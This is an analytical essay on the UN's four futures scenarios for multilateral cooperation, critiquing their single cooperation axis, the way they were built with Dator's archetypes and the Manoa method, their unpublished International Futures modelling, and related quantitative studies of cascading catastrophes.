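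Cooperation is one ingredient of these storylines rather than the axis that orders them, so it can vary in kind. Two of the pathways do not fit naturally on the UN's scale for this reason. In the fossil-fuelled development pathway, states work together effectively on economic growth but much less on the global environment, and emissions soar. In the inequality pathway, cooperation benefits the well-connected part of the world economy and does little for vulnerable people.

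The Global Scenario Group, an international team formed in 1995, sorted futures by type of trajectory into Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions, each with two variants. The variants of Barbarization were Breakdown and Fortress World. In Fortress World, powerful groups work together to protect themselves in enclaves and keep the poor majority outside by force. Eco-communalism, one of the Great Transitions, is a world of largely self-sufficient local communities. Fortress World could well rank above Eco-communalism on a scale of global cooperation, though the group presented Fortress World as a disaster and Eco-communalism as a hopeful, if unlikely, future.

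In *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order*, a 2024 study from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Samson, Kalash and colleagues arrange five futures by how much the international system changes. The five are reform of the existing system, its replacement, a world of blocs, disorder, and a transformed order that follows a global shock. Cooperation does not rise or fall steadily along this list, since disorder comes just before transformation. Samson and colleagues focus more on who leads cooperation. Reform may come from the G7 group of rich democracies or from a coalition of middle powers, and replacement may come from the BRICS+ group of emerging economies or from a broad "global grand bargain". They describe their scenarios as both optimistic and pessimistic, and they allow several to unfold at once.

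Baum and colleagues divide civilisation's possible paths over millions of years or more into four classes: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They judge that a status quo path is unlikely to last into the distant future. Cooperation is not one of their variables. The vertical axis of their graphs is an unspecified measure of civilisation's overall size, which they leave unlabelled because the right quantity to plot depends on one's ethics; someone who values total welfare would plot something different from someone who cares most about the worst off.

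Scenarios can also be built without choosing axes. *International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2024) explains how the UN's disarmament research institute began with 73 factors that might shape the world, cut them to a shortlist, wrote alternative projections for each and used software to group compatible projections into five scenarios. Cooperation is spread over several of the 73 factors, including states' attitude towards multilateralism, the governance of weapons and the governance of outer space, so these can vary separately, which the UN's axis does not allow. This method is slower and harder to explain.

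| Scenario set | What separates the futures | Where cooperation sits |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Degree of joint action | It is the axis |
| *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* | Planetary boundaries; catastrophic risk | Among the targets that each world helps or hinders |
| World Economic Forum, *Four Futures* | Geopolitical stability; technology adoption | Close to the first axis |
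| Shared Socioeconomic Pathways | Difficulty of cutting emissions; difficulty of adapting | Inside the storylines |
| Global Scenario Group | Type of trajectory | Inside the storylines |
| Samson and colleagues | Extent of change to the global order | In who leads and who joins |
| Baum and colleagues | Type of long-term trajectory | Not a variable |
| Grand-Clément | Clusters of compatible projections | Spread over several factors |

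### Objections to a single axis

The level of cooperation can differ from one area to another, so two states can agree on safety standards for a technology while they race to build weapons with it. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) predicts this split for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many fields. Companies and researchers could collaborate on safety research and technical standards while governments develop military systems in secret. The barometer's figures show a comparable split worldwide. Cooperation on technology and climate has grown, while every metric of peace and security has fallen below its pre-pandemic level.

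Defenders of the single axis can reply that cooperation spreads. If success in one area builds trust in others, the different kinds of cooperation will rise and fall together, and one scale will describe them well enough. This assumption underlies the UN's storylines. In Progress, for example, collaboration against a pandemic inspires action on climate change. Max expects much less spillover. He draws on the political scientist Casier's study of relations between the European Union and Russia to argue that practical cooperation rarely softens strategic rivalry, and that rivalry harms practical cooperation mainly when leaders decide it should, for example by imposing sanctions.

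Neither side has strong evidence. Max's argument is conceptual and includes no data on AI, while the UN offers no past case in which success against one hazard spread to others. Casier published his study in 2020, when Russian gas still flowed to Europe despite a deep political crisis. Two years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and much of that trade ended. This history suggests that cooperation in one area can survive ordinary rivalry in others, but that a severe rupture can end it too. A single axis then describes Breakdown fairly well but describes Status Quo and Progress poorly, because in these middle futures states are most likely to cooperate on some things and fight over others. A separate score for each hazard would describe them better.

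Strong cooperation can also do harm, which the UN's scenarios leave out. The problems that remain in Breakthrough, such as the digital divide and ageing populations, all predate that cooperation. But countries that act together can all make the same mistake. In the early 1930s the gold standard, a monetary rule that many countries shared, spread falling prices from one economy to another, and countries that left it early, as Britain did in 1931, generally recovered sooner. A modern equivalent might begin with a joint decision to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If scientists had misjudged the effect on rainfall, the error would reach every region at once, and stopping abruptly would let the suppressed warming return quickly. The UN includes "geoengineering disasters" in its list of 28 risks.

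Cooperation can also concentrate power. Institutions strong enough to enforce a global rule may be hard to remove if they abuse their power, and *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* lists totalitarian governments among catastrophic risks. Even benign integration leaves some people worse off, as in Digitalized Order, where outsourcing digital services across borders weakens workers' bargaining power.

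One possible reply is that joint action, as the UN defines it, includes civil society, which would expose mistakes and resist abuses. This helps only if civil society has influence. If "strong" joint action means the kind that works well and fairly, the axis no longer measures cooperation, because good results are part of the definition. A better reply is that countries acting alone also make serious mistakes, and that no government can manage some hazards, such as a fast-spreading pandemic, by itself. The possibility that cooperation causes harm is therefore a reason to add a fifth scenario, in which close cooperation produces a disaster, rather than to prefer weak cooperation.

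The remaining objection is that an axis with a good end and a bad end steers the reader. The UN's scenario names make it fairly clear which future readers should want, and its report says that continuing with the status quo "is not an option". The UN also has an interest in readers choosing cooperation, since joint action would expand its role. Guterres's preface to the 2026 edition, quoted on the UN's website, urges readers "to act while cooperation can still shape a safer course".

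The UN's four scenarios are not evidence that cooperation works. Their writers chose both the level of joint action and what followed from it, so they built in the link between more joint action and better results. There is nothing wrong with a public body arguing for its purpose, and any set of futures about catastrophe will include some that nearly everyone would rather avoid, whatever their names.

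Neutral scenario names would help a little, but adding two storylines would help more. In one, governments would cooperate closely and still fail to contain the hazard. In the other, the multilateral system would stay weak while a small coalition of countries coped well. The second is plausible because the World Economic Forum found that such coalitions have kept cooperating as global institutions declined. Writers could also state what countries would give up for joint action in each scenario, in money and national control, so that readers can weigh this against the benefits.

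## How the four storylines are written

The UN Futures Lab, the organisation's foresight team, combined three techniques to write the four storylines, according to the United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology*. The team first set the general direction of each scenario using archetypes, which are recurring types of future used as templates. Next, it used the Manoa method to develop the cascades from one risk to the next. It then tested how triggers, which are disruptive outlier events, would change a scenario's course. After that, the team turned to a computer model and a group of experts.

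### Dator's archetypes

Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, started out expecting that good data and models would let him predict the one true future. He gave up on this when he kept finding forecasts that contradicted one another but made sense once he accepted their premises. He began to collect images of the future instead, from company plans, laws, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. As Dator (2009) recounts in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, nearly all of them fitted into one of four piles:

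- Continued growth: the economy keeps expanding, and governments, schools and companies work to keep it that way. Dator calls this the "official" view of the future.
- Collapse: society falls to a lower level of development or dies out, whether from war, economic failure, environmental damage or a meteor.
- Discipline: people decide that growth is harmful or cannot last, and reorganise life around survival, fair distribution and a set of core values, which may be religious, natural or political.
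- Transformation: technologies such as AI and genetic engineering turn humanity into something "posthuman" that spreads beyond Earth.

Dator requires a set of futures to include at least one of each type, though it may contain more than four. His own example for students of space exploration has five, two of them versions of continued growth. He allows no best or worst case, because every type has good and bad features and some people would prefer it. He also rules out a "most likely" future and holds that all four types are equally probable in the long run. He bases each type on different ideas about how the world works, so the four are not high, medium and low settings of the same variables.

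He offers no calculation for the equal probabilities, which make more sense as a rule to give each future equal attention than as an estimate. His neutrality about outcomes is harder to accept when the subject is global catastrophe. He says some people hope to find a simpler life in collapse, but his definition of collapse includes human extinction, which would leave nobody to live that life. The UN therefore had good reason to present its own collapse scenario as a disaster.

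Dator wrote for workshops, where neutrality is useful. In August 2006 his colleagues set up four large rooms in a convention centre as different versions of Hawaii in 2050, and more than 500 residents spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms. In his usual exercise, participants must accept the future they are given and work out how to live well in it. They then name five things to do now to bring about its attractive parts and five to prevent the rest. They design a future they would prefer only later. Readers of the UN's scenarios do none of this and receive four futures already ranked by merit.

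### What the UN changed

Breakdown is recognisably Dator's Collapse. The UN kept his observation that disasters have winners. In Breakdown, the countries and companies with the best satellites and AI grow stronger relative to everyone else. But the UN calls the result "dystopian", and Dator tells workshop organisers never to present Collapse as a worst case.

The UN's Status Quo replaces Dator's continued growth. Dator describes the future that governments hope for, with a vibrant economy that never stops growing. In Status Quo, slow and ineffective decision-making persists, and hopes for a mutually beneficial future fade.

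Breakthrough corresponds loosely to Transformation. Both involve AI and other new technologies, but Dator's Transformation involves the end of humanity in its present form, on an entirely artificial Earth. The people in Breakthrough live in recognisable countries, some with ageing populations, under a multilateral system that works better than today's. A reader could equally classify it as continued growth that has gone well.

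Discipline has no clear counterpart among the UN's scenarios. "Sustainable practices" appear in both Progress and Breakthrough, but nobody in either scenario gives anything up for them. In a Discipline future, citizens might accept rationed energy and a smaller economy in return for a stable climate, either under a binding world agreement or on their own. One of Dator's space futures, for example, is a loose web of self-sufficient communities that trade only to keep harmony with their neighbours. The UN gives no reason for leaving Discipline out, but it may have done so because a type of future that could sit at either end of the cooperation axis is hard to place in a set arranged along it.

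The UN put Progress in the vacant place, but Progress is a step towards Breakthrough, not a distinct type of future. Its main results are shared data, cleaner energy, better health care and less harmful disinformation, all of which recur in stronger form in Breakthrough. Dator distinguishes this kind of graded variation from his own method.

In the UN's defence, it applied the archetypes to "the multilateral landscape" and not to whole societies. Dator permits this, since he uses the four types as a template for the futures of anything, but the template still has four parts. Stuart Candy, one of the main organisers of the Hawaii event, turned them into questions about how a system could continue, fall apart, be directed, or change altogether. Future Fabulators' online guide for scenario writers, *Scenario methods*, reproduces these questions. In a directed multilateral system, states might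 let a world body set each country's emissions and penalise those that exceeded their limit. That scenario would have shown strong cooperation with a drawback, which none of the four published scenarios does.

Adapting the archetypes is common. In *Fun with scenario archetypes*, the futurist Andy Hines credits Dator and Wendy Schultz, who elaborated them, as key influences on his own version. UNDP, the UN's development agency, names its four Baseline, Collapse, New Equilibrium and Transformation. New Equilibrium differs from Discipline in that, as its name suggests, the system settles into a different balance. UNDP thus kept a distinct third type where the risk report has a midpoint.

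### Schultz's Manoa method

Archetypes give a writer a direction but few details. Schultz and other students of Dator's developed a way to supply those details, according to *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a review of some two dozen techniques. The writer begins with three strong trends, such as an ageing population, cheaper AI and hotter summers, and explores each one with a futures wheel, a diagram with the trend at the centre and rings of consequences around it. An ageing population leads to a shortage of workers in the first ring, which leads to higher pay for carers and more immigration in the second.

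Next, the writer fills in a cross-impact matrix, a grid with the three trends listed both down the side and along the top. In each cell, the writer notes how the trend in that row affects the trend in that column. For example, hotter summers kill more people in an ageing population, and cheaper AI could do some of the work of caring for older people. Three trends produce six interactions, not counting each trend's effect on itself. The writer then has enough material to answer questions about this future or write it up as a full scenario.

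Future Fabulators reproduce a somewhat different account of the method, in which the writer starts from three to five independent "weak signals" (early signs of change), checks the finished future for depth and gives it a summary metaphor or title. The aim is a surprising world at least 25 years away. Bishop and colleagues want trends that are nearly indisputable, so they class the method among those that produce a single baseline future. Starting from such strong trends tends to lead to a future that most people already expect.

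Under either account, the method produces only one future, though a richly detailed one, so it makes sense to combine it with archetypes. In a 2009 comparison of four scenario methods, quoted by Future Fabulators, Schultz and Andrew Curry found that the Manoa method produced a wide range of detail and that archetypes guaranteed a spread of worldviews. They concluded that no method was perfect by itself and recommended layering several.

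The UN also altered the Manoa method. Each of its scenarios has one lead hazard instead of three equal drivers, and the other risks follow from that hazard. This keeps the futures wheel but loses much of the cross-impact step, in which separate changes interact. The UN says it chose the other risks by how strongly survey respondents had connected them.

The United Nations cites a 2003 work called *Systemic Scenarios* for its method and names Schultz as the author, but Bishop and colleagues attribute a master's thesis with the same title and year to two of Schultz's students, Sandra Burchsted and Christian Crews. Burchsted and Crews replaced the matrix with a causal model, a diagram of how consequences feed back on one another. If the Futures Lab followed them, it should have a causal diagram for each scenario, but the UN has published none. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Futures Studies*,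 Schultz, Crews and Richard Lum described another method that uses feedback loops. They criticised the popular two-axis grid for trying to create four unique futures from only two drivers, and a single cooperation axis has only one driver.

The UN's scenarios are laid out most like the SRI matrix, a technique that the UN does not cite. The Stanford Research Institute developed the matrix in the 1970s. It has a column for each scenario and a row for each aspect of the world, such as population or technology, and participants fill in the cells. The columns are often an expected future, a best case, a worst case and a highly different future. The UN likewise describes each of its four futures under the same four headings, which makes them easy to compare: environmental, societal, technological, and misinformation and disinformation. Bishop and colleagues warn, though, that many people already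 have an intuitive sense of the best and worst cases, so filling in those columns may teach them little.

### The missing triggers

The United Nations defines triggers as "potential outlier events" that could significantly alter the risk landscape and for which the multilateral system may be least prepared. It cites sources for the archetypes, the Manoa method and the computer model, but not for triggers. It doesn't name any triggers in the annex, in the report or on the web page for the scenarios. The viral video and the cyber failure are sudden enough to qualify, but the UN presents them as lead hazards. The published storylines are shortened, so the triggers may appear in longer, unpublished versions.

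This is a loss, because a trigger could show whether a good future is stable. Survey respondents thought multilateral institutions were least prepared for space-based events such as solar storms, so one of these is an obvious candidate. Trend impact analysis, a technique in the review by Bishop and colleagues, requires a writer to specify when an event's first effects appear, when they peak and how severe they are, and where the trend finally settles. If a solar storm knocked out satellites and power grids in Progress while governments were still distributing vaccines, the writer would have to decide whether countries kept sharing vaccines or began to hoard them, and whether cooperation ever returned to its earlier level.

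### The four futures in full

When Breakdown begins, the multilateral system is already too strained to act. Governments widely abandon their climate commitments, temperatures rise faster and major ice shelves collapse. The sea floods large coastal cities and makes several small island states uninhabitable, while extreme weather destroys ecosystems. Droughts, heatwaves and floods ruin farming and cause famine. People flee chaotically to neighbouring areas and regions, which widens inequality. Countries and companies with satellites and AI can monitor the environment and protect their own people, but they do not share what they know, so most other countries cannot act before the next risk arrives. As governments turn inward, they also stop exchanging statistics, people lose a common basis of accepted science, and misinformation is used to manipulate opinion and policy. By the end, capable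 regions guard their gains by legal and military means, weaker countries suffer civil strife, and global cooperation has collapsed completely.

In Status Quo, joint action is uncoordinated and the main hazard is disinformation. A convincing series of fake videos shows a country preparing for war against one of its allies, and the makers quickly translate it into local languages. People in countries with poor digital literacy and weak cybersecurity cannot tell that it is fake. Many governments respond by isolating their digital, satellite and communication networks from one another, and cyberattacks increase as trust declines. The environmental consequences are arguably the most inventive part of the four storylines. Governments now treat disinformation as a matter of national security, so they invest heavily in data centres and digital manufacturing, which use more fossil fuel, require more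 rare earth mining and produce large amounts of electronic waste. New disinformation campaigns target public health and migration. The scenario ends with divided societies that are more exposed to pandemics and large-scale conflict.

Progress opens with a new pandemic in a world that has learned from COVID-19. Governments and international organisations share information, vaccines and protective equipment, which limits both the spread of the disease and the economic damage. The medical technology they used later improves telemedicine and diagnostics, although people in wealthier countries receive most of the benefit. The success inspires new international initiatives on renewable energy, transport and resilient infrastructure, and large-scale pollution falls. Countries exchange more data and begin to govern frontier technologies together, but the technologies spread unevenly and develop faster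 than the rules. Verified information counters harmful disinformation in many regions but fails to reach others. By the end, most people are better off than today, but the world is still markedly unequal.

In Breakthrough, a sudden cybersecurity breakdown threatens to leave billions in "digital darkness", but nations and companies resolve it within hours. They then extend their collaboration to AI, quantum computing and advanced energy. Greater trust leads countries to share more health data, so doctors detect outbreaks sooner and the risk of a pandemic falls. Efficient energy technology limits warming, and joint conservation work lets ecosystems recover. Social cohesion improves as people come to trust the digital world, though bias and the digital divide remain. The multilateral system gains legitimacy, but structural inequalities persist.

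In both Progress and Breakthrough, the danger is resolved in the opening paragraph and the rest describes the benefits. Breakthrough leaves out who found the fault, what companies told governments, and which decision could have gone wrong. Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios to draw attention to such moments. A ministry that hoped to copy the success would learn little beyond the need for rapid coordination.

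### One cascade, link by link

The United Nations says its cascades are "rooted in the findings of the perception survey". It published the strongest links of the ten most connected risks, so readers can compare them with the main chain in Breakdown.

| Link in Breakdown | Published survey results |
|---|---|
| Failing cooperation makes states abandon climate commitments | No such link; the writers supplied it |
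| Abandoned commitments lead to natural hazards | A strong link |
| Collapsing ice shelves flood coastal cities | Too specific for the survey; the writers supplied it |
| Extreme weather destroys ecosystems | Respondents linked biodiversity decline to inaction on climate change |
| Droughts and floods cause famine | Famine is not one of the 28 risks; the writers supplied it |
| Famine drives mass movement | Respondents linked mass movement to inaction on climate change |
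| Chaotic movement widens inequality | No such link; the writers supplied it |
| Inequality leads to civil strife | A strong link between inequality and the collapse of social cohesion |
| Inequality and tension destroy global cooperation | No such link; the writers supplied it |

The UN published only the strongest links, so the absence of a link does not mean that respondents denied it. Respondents linked inaction on climate change separately to natural hazards, biodiversity decline, resource shortages and the mass movement of people. The writers arranged several of these in a sequence, in which hazards cause famine and famine causes migration. The two structures call for different policies. If the sequence is right, food aid could prevent much of the migration. If climate change also causes migration directly, for example by putting people's homes under water, food aid would prevent less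 of it.

In Breakdown's climate story, failed cooperation starts the disaster, and the disaster then ends what cooperation remains. Neither link appears in the published survey results. The collapse of multilateral institutions was one of the 28 risks, so respondents could have named it as a cause or a result, but it is absent from the published top ten and from the risks listed beside them. The survey therefore supports other parts of the story, but these two links come from the writers.

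The ice-shelf link also omits a physical step. Ice shelves already float, so their collapse adds almost nothing to sea level directly. The sea rises afterwards, as the glaciers the shelves held back flow faster into the ocean, which can take decades or centuries. The scenario ends in 2050, so how much flooding is believable depends largely on when the shelves collapse, and the UN gives no date.

Progress and Breakthrough have even less support, because their cascades consist of benefits and the survey asked only how risks cause and worsen one another. Some of these benefits are the reverse of a harmful link. For example, if disease outbreaks cause financial crises, containing an outbreak should protect the economy. But the central step in Progress, in which success against a pandemic inspires action on climate change, is not the reverse of any link between risks, so no survey answer could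 have supported it.

### Four combinations out of sixteen

Of the 16 possible combinations of cooperation level and lead hazard, the UN wrote the four on the diagonal.

| Joint action | Natural hazards | Disinformation | New pandemic | Cyber failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsing | Breakdown | | | |
| Uncoordinated | | Status Quo | | |
| Improved | | | Progress | |
| Strong | | | | Breakthrough |

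This arrangement completely confounds cooperation with the hazard. Suppose an analyst scored the damage in the four futures as 10, 6, 3 and 1. One reader could attribute the whole decline to better cooperation, and another could attribute all of it to milder hazards. Both explanations fit the scores, so the four futures give no basis for choosing between them.

In a simple model, damage is the sum of an effect of cooperation and an effect of the hazard. An analyst has to estimate seven quantities: a baseline, three differences between levels of cooperation and three differences between hazards. The four storylines provide only four scores, which is too few. Three more storylines would be enough if the writers chose them to link the existing four, for example by running each of the first three hazards at the next level of cooperation up. This works only if cooperation reduces damage by the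 same amount whatever the hazard. If it helps more against a pandemic than against melting ice, which seems likely, the analyst needs storylines for all 16 combinations of cooperation level and hazard.

The four hazards can be matched to the four levels of cooperation in 24 ways, and the UN does not explain why it chose this one. The opposite order, with a cyber failure under collapsed cooperation and vanishing ice shelves under strong cooperation, would probably have produced a much less dramatic contrast. Those two combinations would also be the most useful to add, because together with Breakdown and Breakthrough they would let readers compare each of these hazards at both ends of the axis, and both hazards at the same level of cooperation.

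In the first, computer networks fail worldwide while governments barely communicate, and each suspects an attack. Officials refuse to let foreign engineers examine their systems, companies hide their faulty code for fear of reprisals, and hospitals and payment systems stay down for weeks in countries without their own specialists. The greatest danger is that a government retaliates against the wrong country. Some things could still go better than in a connected world. States that had already isolated their networks, as many do in Status Quo, might escape the failure, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to restore service even without a treaty. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, although many machines needed repair by hand and some airlines took days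 to recover. A worldwide attack would be harder to fix, but the fast repair in Breakthrough may be due as much to the nature of software as to diplomacy.

In the strong-cooperation storyline, the ice-shelf collapse needs a different cause because governments have kept their climate promises. The writers could attribute it to oceans releasing heat they absorbed decades earlier. Countries share satellite data, so coastal cities have some years of warning. A common fund pays for sea walls, grain exporters agree not to restrict sales, and neighbouring states offer displaced islanders a legal right to settle. The islands are still lost, and cities that need sea walls before the fund can pay for them still flood. This future might lose more land and property than Status Quo but far fewer lives than Breakdown. The difference between it and Breakdown would be the writers' estimate of what cooperation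 can save once the ice has gone. The UN's set has no equivalent figure or passage.

The UN's scenarios can be defended as illustrations, which don't have to meet the standards of a controlled experiment. The UN says they are "not predictions of the future". Few people would read 16 storylines, and giving each hazard one scenario covers a wide range of dangers in eight pages. Dator also changes nearly everything from one future to the next. Each UN storyline can be read on its own as an account of how one disaster might spread or be contained.

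The reply is weaker for comparisons between the futures, which the UN invites readers to make. The UN says the four futures illustrate "how more or less joint multilateral action could impact" the Global Vulnerabilities, and its executive summary bases the choice facing policymakers on the "stark differences" between them. Those differences reflect both cooperation and hazard, and the share due to each is unknown.

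Readers can still make some comparisons because every scenario covers all four clusters. Pandemics become more likely in Status Quo and less likely in Breakthrough, and cyberattacks increase in Status Quo after countries stop trusting one another. But these passages describe side effects of other disasters, and no two scenarios show the same outbreak or network failure at different levels of cooperation.

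## Putting numbers on the storylines

After drafting its storylines, the UN Futures Lab turned to International Futures, a computer model of the world from the University of Denver's Pardee Institute. The institute had also estimated the likelihood of each risk when the UN drew up its list. Somebody has to convert statements such as "climate commitments are widely abandoned" into quantities the model can use, and much of the judgement in the exercise goes into that conversion.

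### From sentence to parameter

The United Nations briefly describes the conversion in its annex. The modellers condensed each narrative, isolated its core drivers and matched them to variables in the model. They then made assumptions about which variables would change and by how much. Modellers in such exercises normally compare the result with a base case, which is a run of the same model without the scenario's changes, and report the difference.

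In Breakdown, for example, countries stop sharing knowledge and data. A modeller might represent this as slower growth in productivity. International Futures calculates output with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, which in its simplest form is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, often about a third. A is productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Suppose A grows by 1.5 per cent a year in the base case. If the modeller cuts this to 1 per cent for Breakdown, output after 25 years is about 12 per cent lower, not counting any further loss from lower investment. If the modeller cuts it to 0.5 per cent, output is 22 per cent lower. The storyline is consistent with either rate and does not specify when the slowdown starts. If countries stop sharing knowledge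 only in 2040, the cut to 1 per cent lowers output in 2050 by just 5 per cent.

Past events can narrow the choice of numbers. A modeller could look at how much productivity slowed in countries that cut themselves off from trade, though few of those cases resemble a worldwide collapse of cooperation.

### What International Futures contains

International Futures is a set of linked models covering 188 countries, according to the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's *Model Documentation*. Separate models cover population, the economy, education, health, energy, agriculture, infrastructure, the environment, governance and international politics. The health model distinguishes 15 causes of death, and the energy model distinguishes six types of energy. The models exchange results as they run. For example, the economic model passes income per person to all the others, and the energy model's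 estimates of energy production replace the economic model's own.

The program works through one year at a time, normally to 2100, and each year's results become the starting point for the next. It is also "myopic": the people, companies and governments in it respond mostly to present conditions. A government in the model would not stockpile grain for a famine it expected in five years. IAMC's *Policy* notes that users can change any parameter or starting value, so a modeller who wants the stockpile can add it by hand.

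International Futures suits a study of cooperation because it covers more subjects than most models of its type. It calculates population and income itself, while most others take those figures from elsewhere and concentrate on energy, land and climate. It also estimates national power and both friendly and hostile relations between states. Its treatment of the environment is simpler, and IAMC describes it as "considerably less developed" than in typical models. The model covers carbon dioxide, temperature, rainfall, water, forests and fossil fuel reserves, but the documentation does not mention ice shelves.

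The UN has not published how the modellers entered the four lead hazards. The table gives one plausible way to do it.

| Lead hazard | Where a modeller could enter it | What the run would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards (Breakdown) | Lower crop yields, lost infrastructure, more migration | The collapse of the ice shelves |
| Disinformation (Status Quo) | Weaker governance, more hostile relations between states | The videos and how people react to them |
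| New pandemic (Progress) | Higher death rates, fewer workers | How the disease spreads from week to week |
| Cyber failure (Breakthrough) | Almost nowhere | The crisis itself, which is over within hours |

The model represents Breakthrough least well because it runs in one-year steps. A run of Breakthrough can include only what follows the crisis, such as cleaner energy and faster growth. The modeller has to assume that cooperation produces those benefits, and the model then calculates their effects on everything else.

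Once the modeller has chosen settings for each hazard and each level of cooperation, running all 16 combinations takes little more effort than running four, which is a large advantage over written storylines. The UN does not report any such runs.

### What the UN published

The report prints shortened versions of the scenarios, which the United Nations says "do not include the results of the modeling data". The scenario chapter cites the model, International Futures, only once, in a note to the statement that countries in Breakthrough adopt efficient energy technologies and sustainable practices, "limiting the rise in global temperatures". The note gives no temperature, year or comparison with another scenario, and the web version of the scenarios omits the note. The Pardee Institute's page on the report mentions the modelling but gives no settings or results. Neither a longer version of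 the scenarios nor the model's parameters and outputs appear to be public.

The only claim that cites the model is vague, and it concerns the environment, where International Futures is weaker than its peers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimates of warming for 2041 to 2060 range from 1.6°C with very low emissions to 2.4°C with very high emissions. So by the time the scenarios end, even a very successful Breakthrough might be only about 0.8°C cooler than a future in which states made no effort. That difference matters a great deal for heatwaves and crops, but readers of the storylines would probably imagine a larger one.

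According to the United Nations, the modelling served "to strengthen the robustness of the scenarios". It could have done so if a model run had contradicted a draft storyline and the writers had revised it, but the UN does not mention any such revision. If the modellers simply entered a storyline's assumptions and got its conclusions back, the run added detail but very little support for the storyline.

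One page per scenario would have given readers enough to judge it. The page would list each parameter the modellers changed, its value in the base case and in the scenario, the year of the change, the evidence for the size of the change, and the main results for 2050. Because the model is free and open source, anyone could then repeat the run.

### Runs with published results

Researchers have reported such results for other futures, including a set of geopolitical disruptions modeled with International Futures. In one of these, called Protectionist Victory, trade barriers rise around the world, which makes it the closest of the set to Breakdown. The table shows how four of the futures differ from the model's Base Case, which has no major disruption.

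| Future | World GDP | People in extreme poverty | Countries at higher risk of instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protectionist Victory | $18 trillion lower | 25 million more | 63 more |
| New Cold War (China and the United States) | $34.5 trillion lower | 22.6 million more | 46 more |
| Constrained Energy (Middle East conflict) | $54.4 trillion lower | 23 million more | 26 more |
| Accelerated Renewables | $46.4 trillion lower | 16 million more | 24 more |

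The GDP figures are probably totals over many years. A loss of $54.4 trillion in a single year would be about half of today's world output and would surely push far more than 23 million people into extreme poverty.

Protectionist Victory has the smallest loss of GDP in the table but the largest increases in poverty and instability, so it could be ranked the best or the worst of the four futures depending on the measure. Accelerated Renewables, a worldwide push for clean energy, also leaves GDP well below the Base Case. Renewable power has become much cheaper since these runs, and a new run might give a different result. But the UN presents the move to clean energy as having only benefits in both Progress and Breakthrough, while this run of the same model shows a large cost.

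The UN Environment Programme used International Futures alongside other models for its *Global Environment Outlook 7*, launched in December 2025. The programme compared a continuation of current trends with two "transformation pathways", one based mainly on new technology and the other on changes in values and consumption. Relative to current trends, these pathways would lift more than 100 million people out of extreme poverty and 200 million out of hunger, and prevent 9 million premature deaths. These figures come from a summary by the Pardee Institute, two of whose researchers were lead authors of the scenario chapters.

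Because the two good futures differ in kind, readers can ask which route they would prefer. But the figures only estimate what the transformation would be worth if governments carried it out. The modellers assumed the changes in energy, food and finance, so the runs provide no evidence on how much international cooperation those changes would take or how likely states are to provide it.

Climate researchers have gone furthest in quantifying storylines, with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. For the five narratives, one team projected population and three teams projected income. Six modelling groups then used these projections as common inputs to calculate energy use, land use and emissions. Because several groups ran the same storyline, readers can see how much a result depends on the choice of model. In the original figures, world population in 2100 is about 7 billion in the sustainability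 pathway and 12.6 billion in regional rivalry, the pathway closest to Breakdown. Average income in 2100 is about $20,000 in regional rivalry and $140,000 in the fossil-fuelled pathway, where states cooperate closely on growth.

That prosperous pathway, in which countries cooperate on growth but not on climate, is also the hottest. The climate panel's best estimate for the end of the century is 4.4°C of warming on the fossil-fuelled pathway and 3.6°C under regional rivalry, assuming no new climate policies in either case.

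### Several catastrophes at once

None of these runs includes a disaster that kills 10 per cent of humanity. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024) is a rare attempt to put numbers on events of that size. It starts from five written futures to 2075: a climate cataclysm, a third world war, runaway AI, the escape of synthetic organisms from laboratories, and a long boom that ends in collapse. Undheim and Ahmad wanted to know how many major hazards would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction.

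They had hoped to use 64 indicators but found the data too poor and settled on 19, such as GDP and trade as a share of GDP. They extended each indicator's past trend to 2075 and changed its growth rate to fit the events in each narrative. A "high" impact changed the rate by 50 per cent, a "medium" one by 30 per cent and a "low" one by 10 per cent or less. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would slow to 1.5 per cent after a high negative impact. In most of the single-catastrophe runs, growth slowed but did not turn negative.

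Undheim and Ahmad then combined the futures, pairing runaway AI with synthetic biology and with the climate cataclysm. Another run combined the boom and collapse with the climate cataclysm and a crisis of governance. In a last "monster" run, everything went wrong within the same 50 years.

The world economy recovered within 25 years of a single catastrophe, however severe, but several in quick succession around 2050 sent it into a long depression from which it had not visibly recovered by 2075. Undheim and Ahmad conclude that, with a modest interaction between the shocks, three to five catastrophes would be enough to set humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

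### How far the assumptions decide the result

Undheim and Ahmad based recovery from a single shock on the Great Depression. They assumed the effects would last about a decade and be worst in the first five to seven years. Under this rule, an economy recovers within 25 years whatever the shock. For the combined runs, they replaced the rule with negative growth and "minimal rebound till 2075", and in the monster run they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3. The contrast between recovery and lasting depression therefore came largely from their assumptions.

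Of these assumptions, the rebound in growth has the largest effect on the outcome, far larger than the interaction between shocks. Suppose two catastrophes each destroy 30 per cent of output. Together they leave 49 per cent, and at 3 per cent growth a year the economy returns to its old size in 24 years. If the interaction multiplies the combined loss by 1.3, 34 per cent is left and recovery takes about 37 years. With no multiplier but only 1 per cent growth, recovery takes 72 years, and with no growth it never happens. The evidence for the assumed rebound is thin. The Great Depression left factories, farms and nearly all workers in place, which a nuclear winter would not do.

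The number of catastrophes needed for severe effects also depends on the assumptions. When Undheim and Ahmad assumed that two simultaneous events only doubled the damage, severe effects began at five to seven events. With stronger interactions, the threshold fell to between three and five, and they give it as "two or more" in their conclusion.

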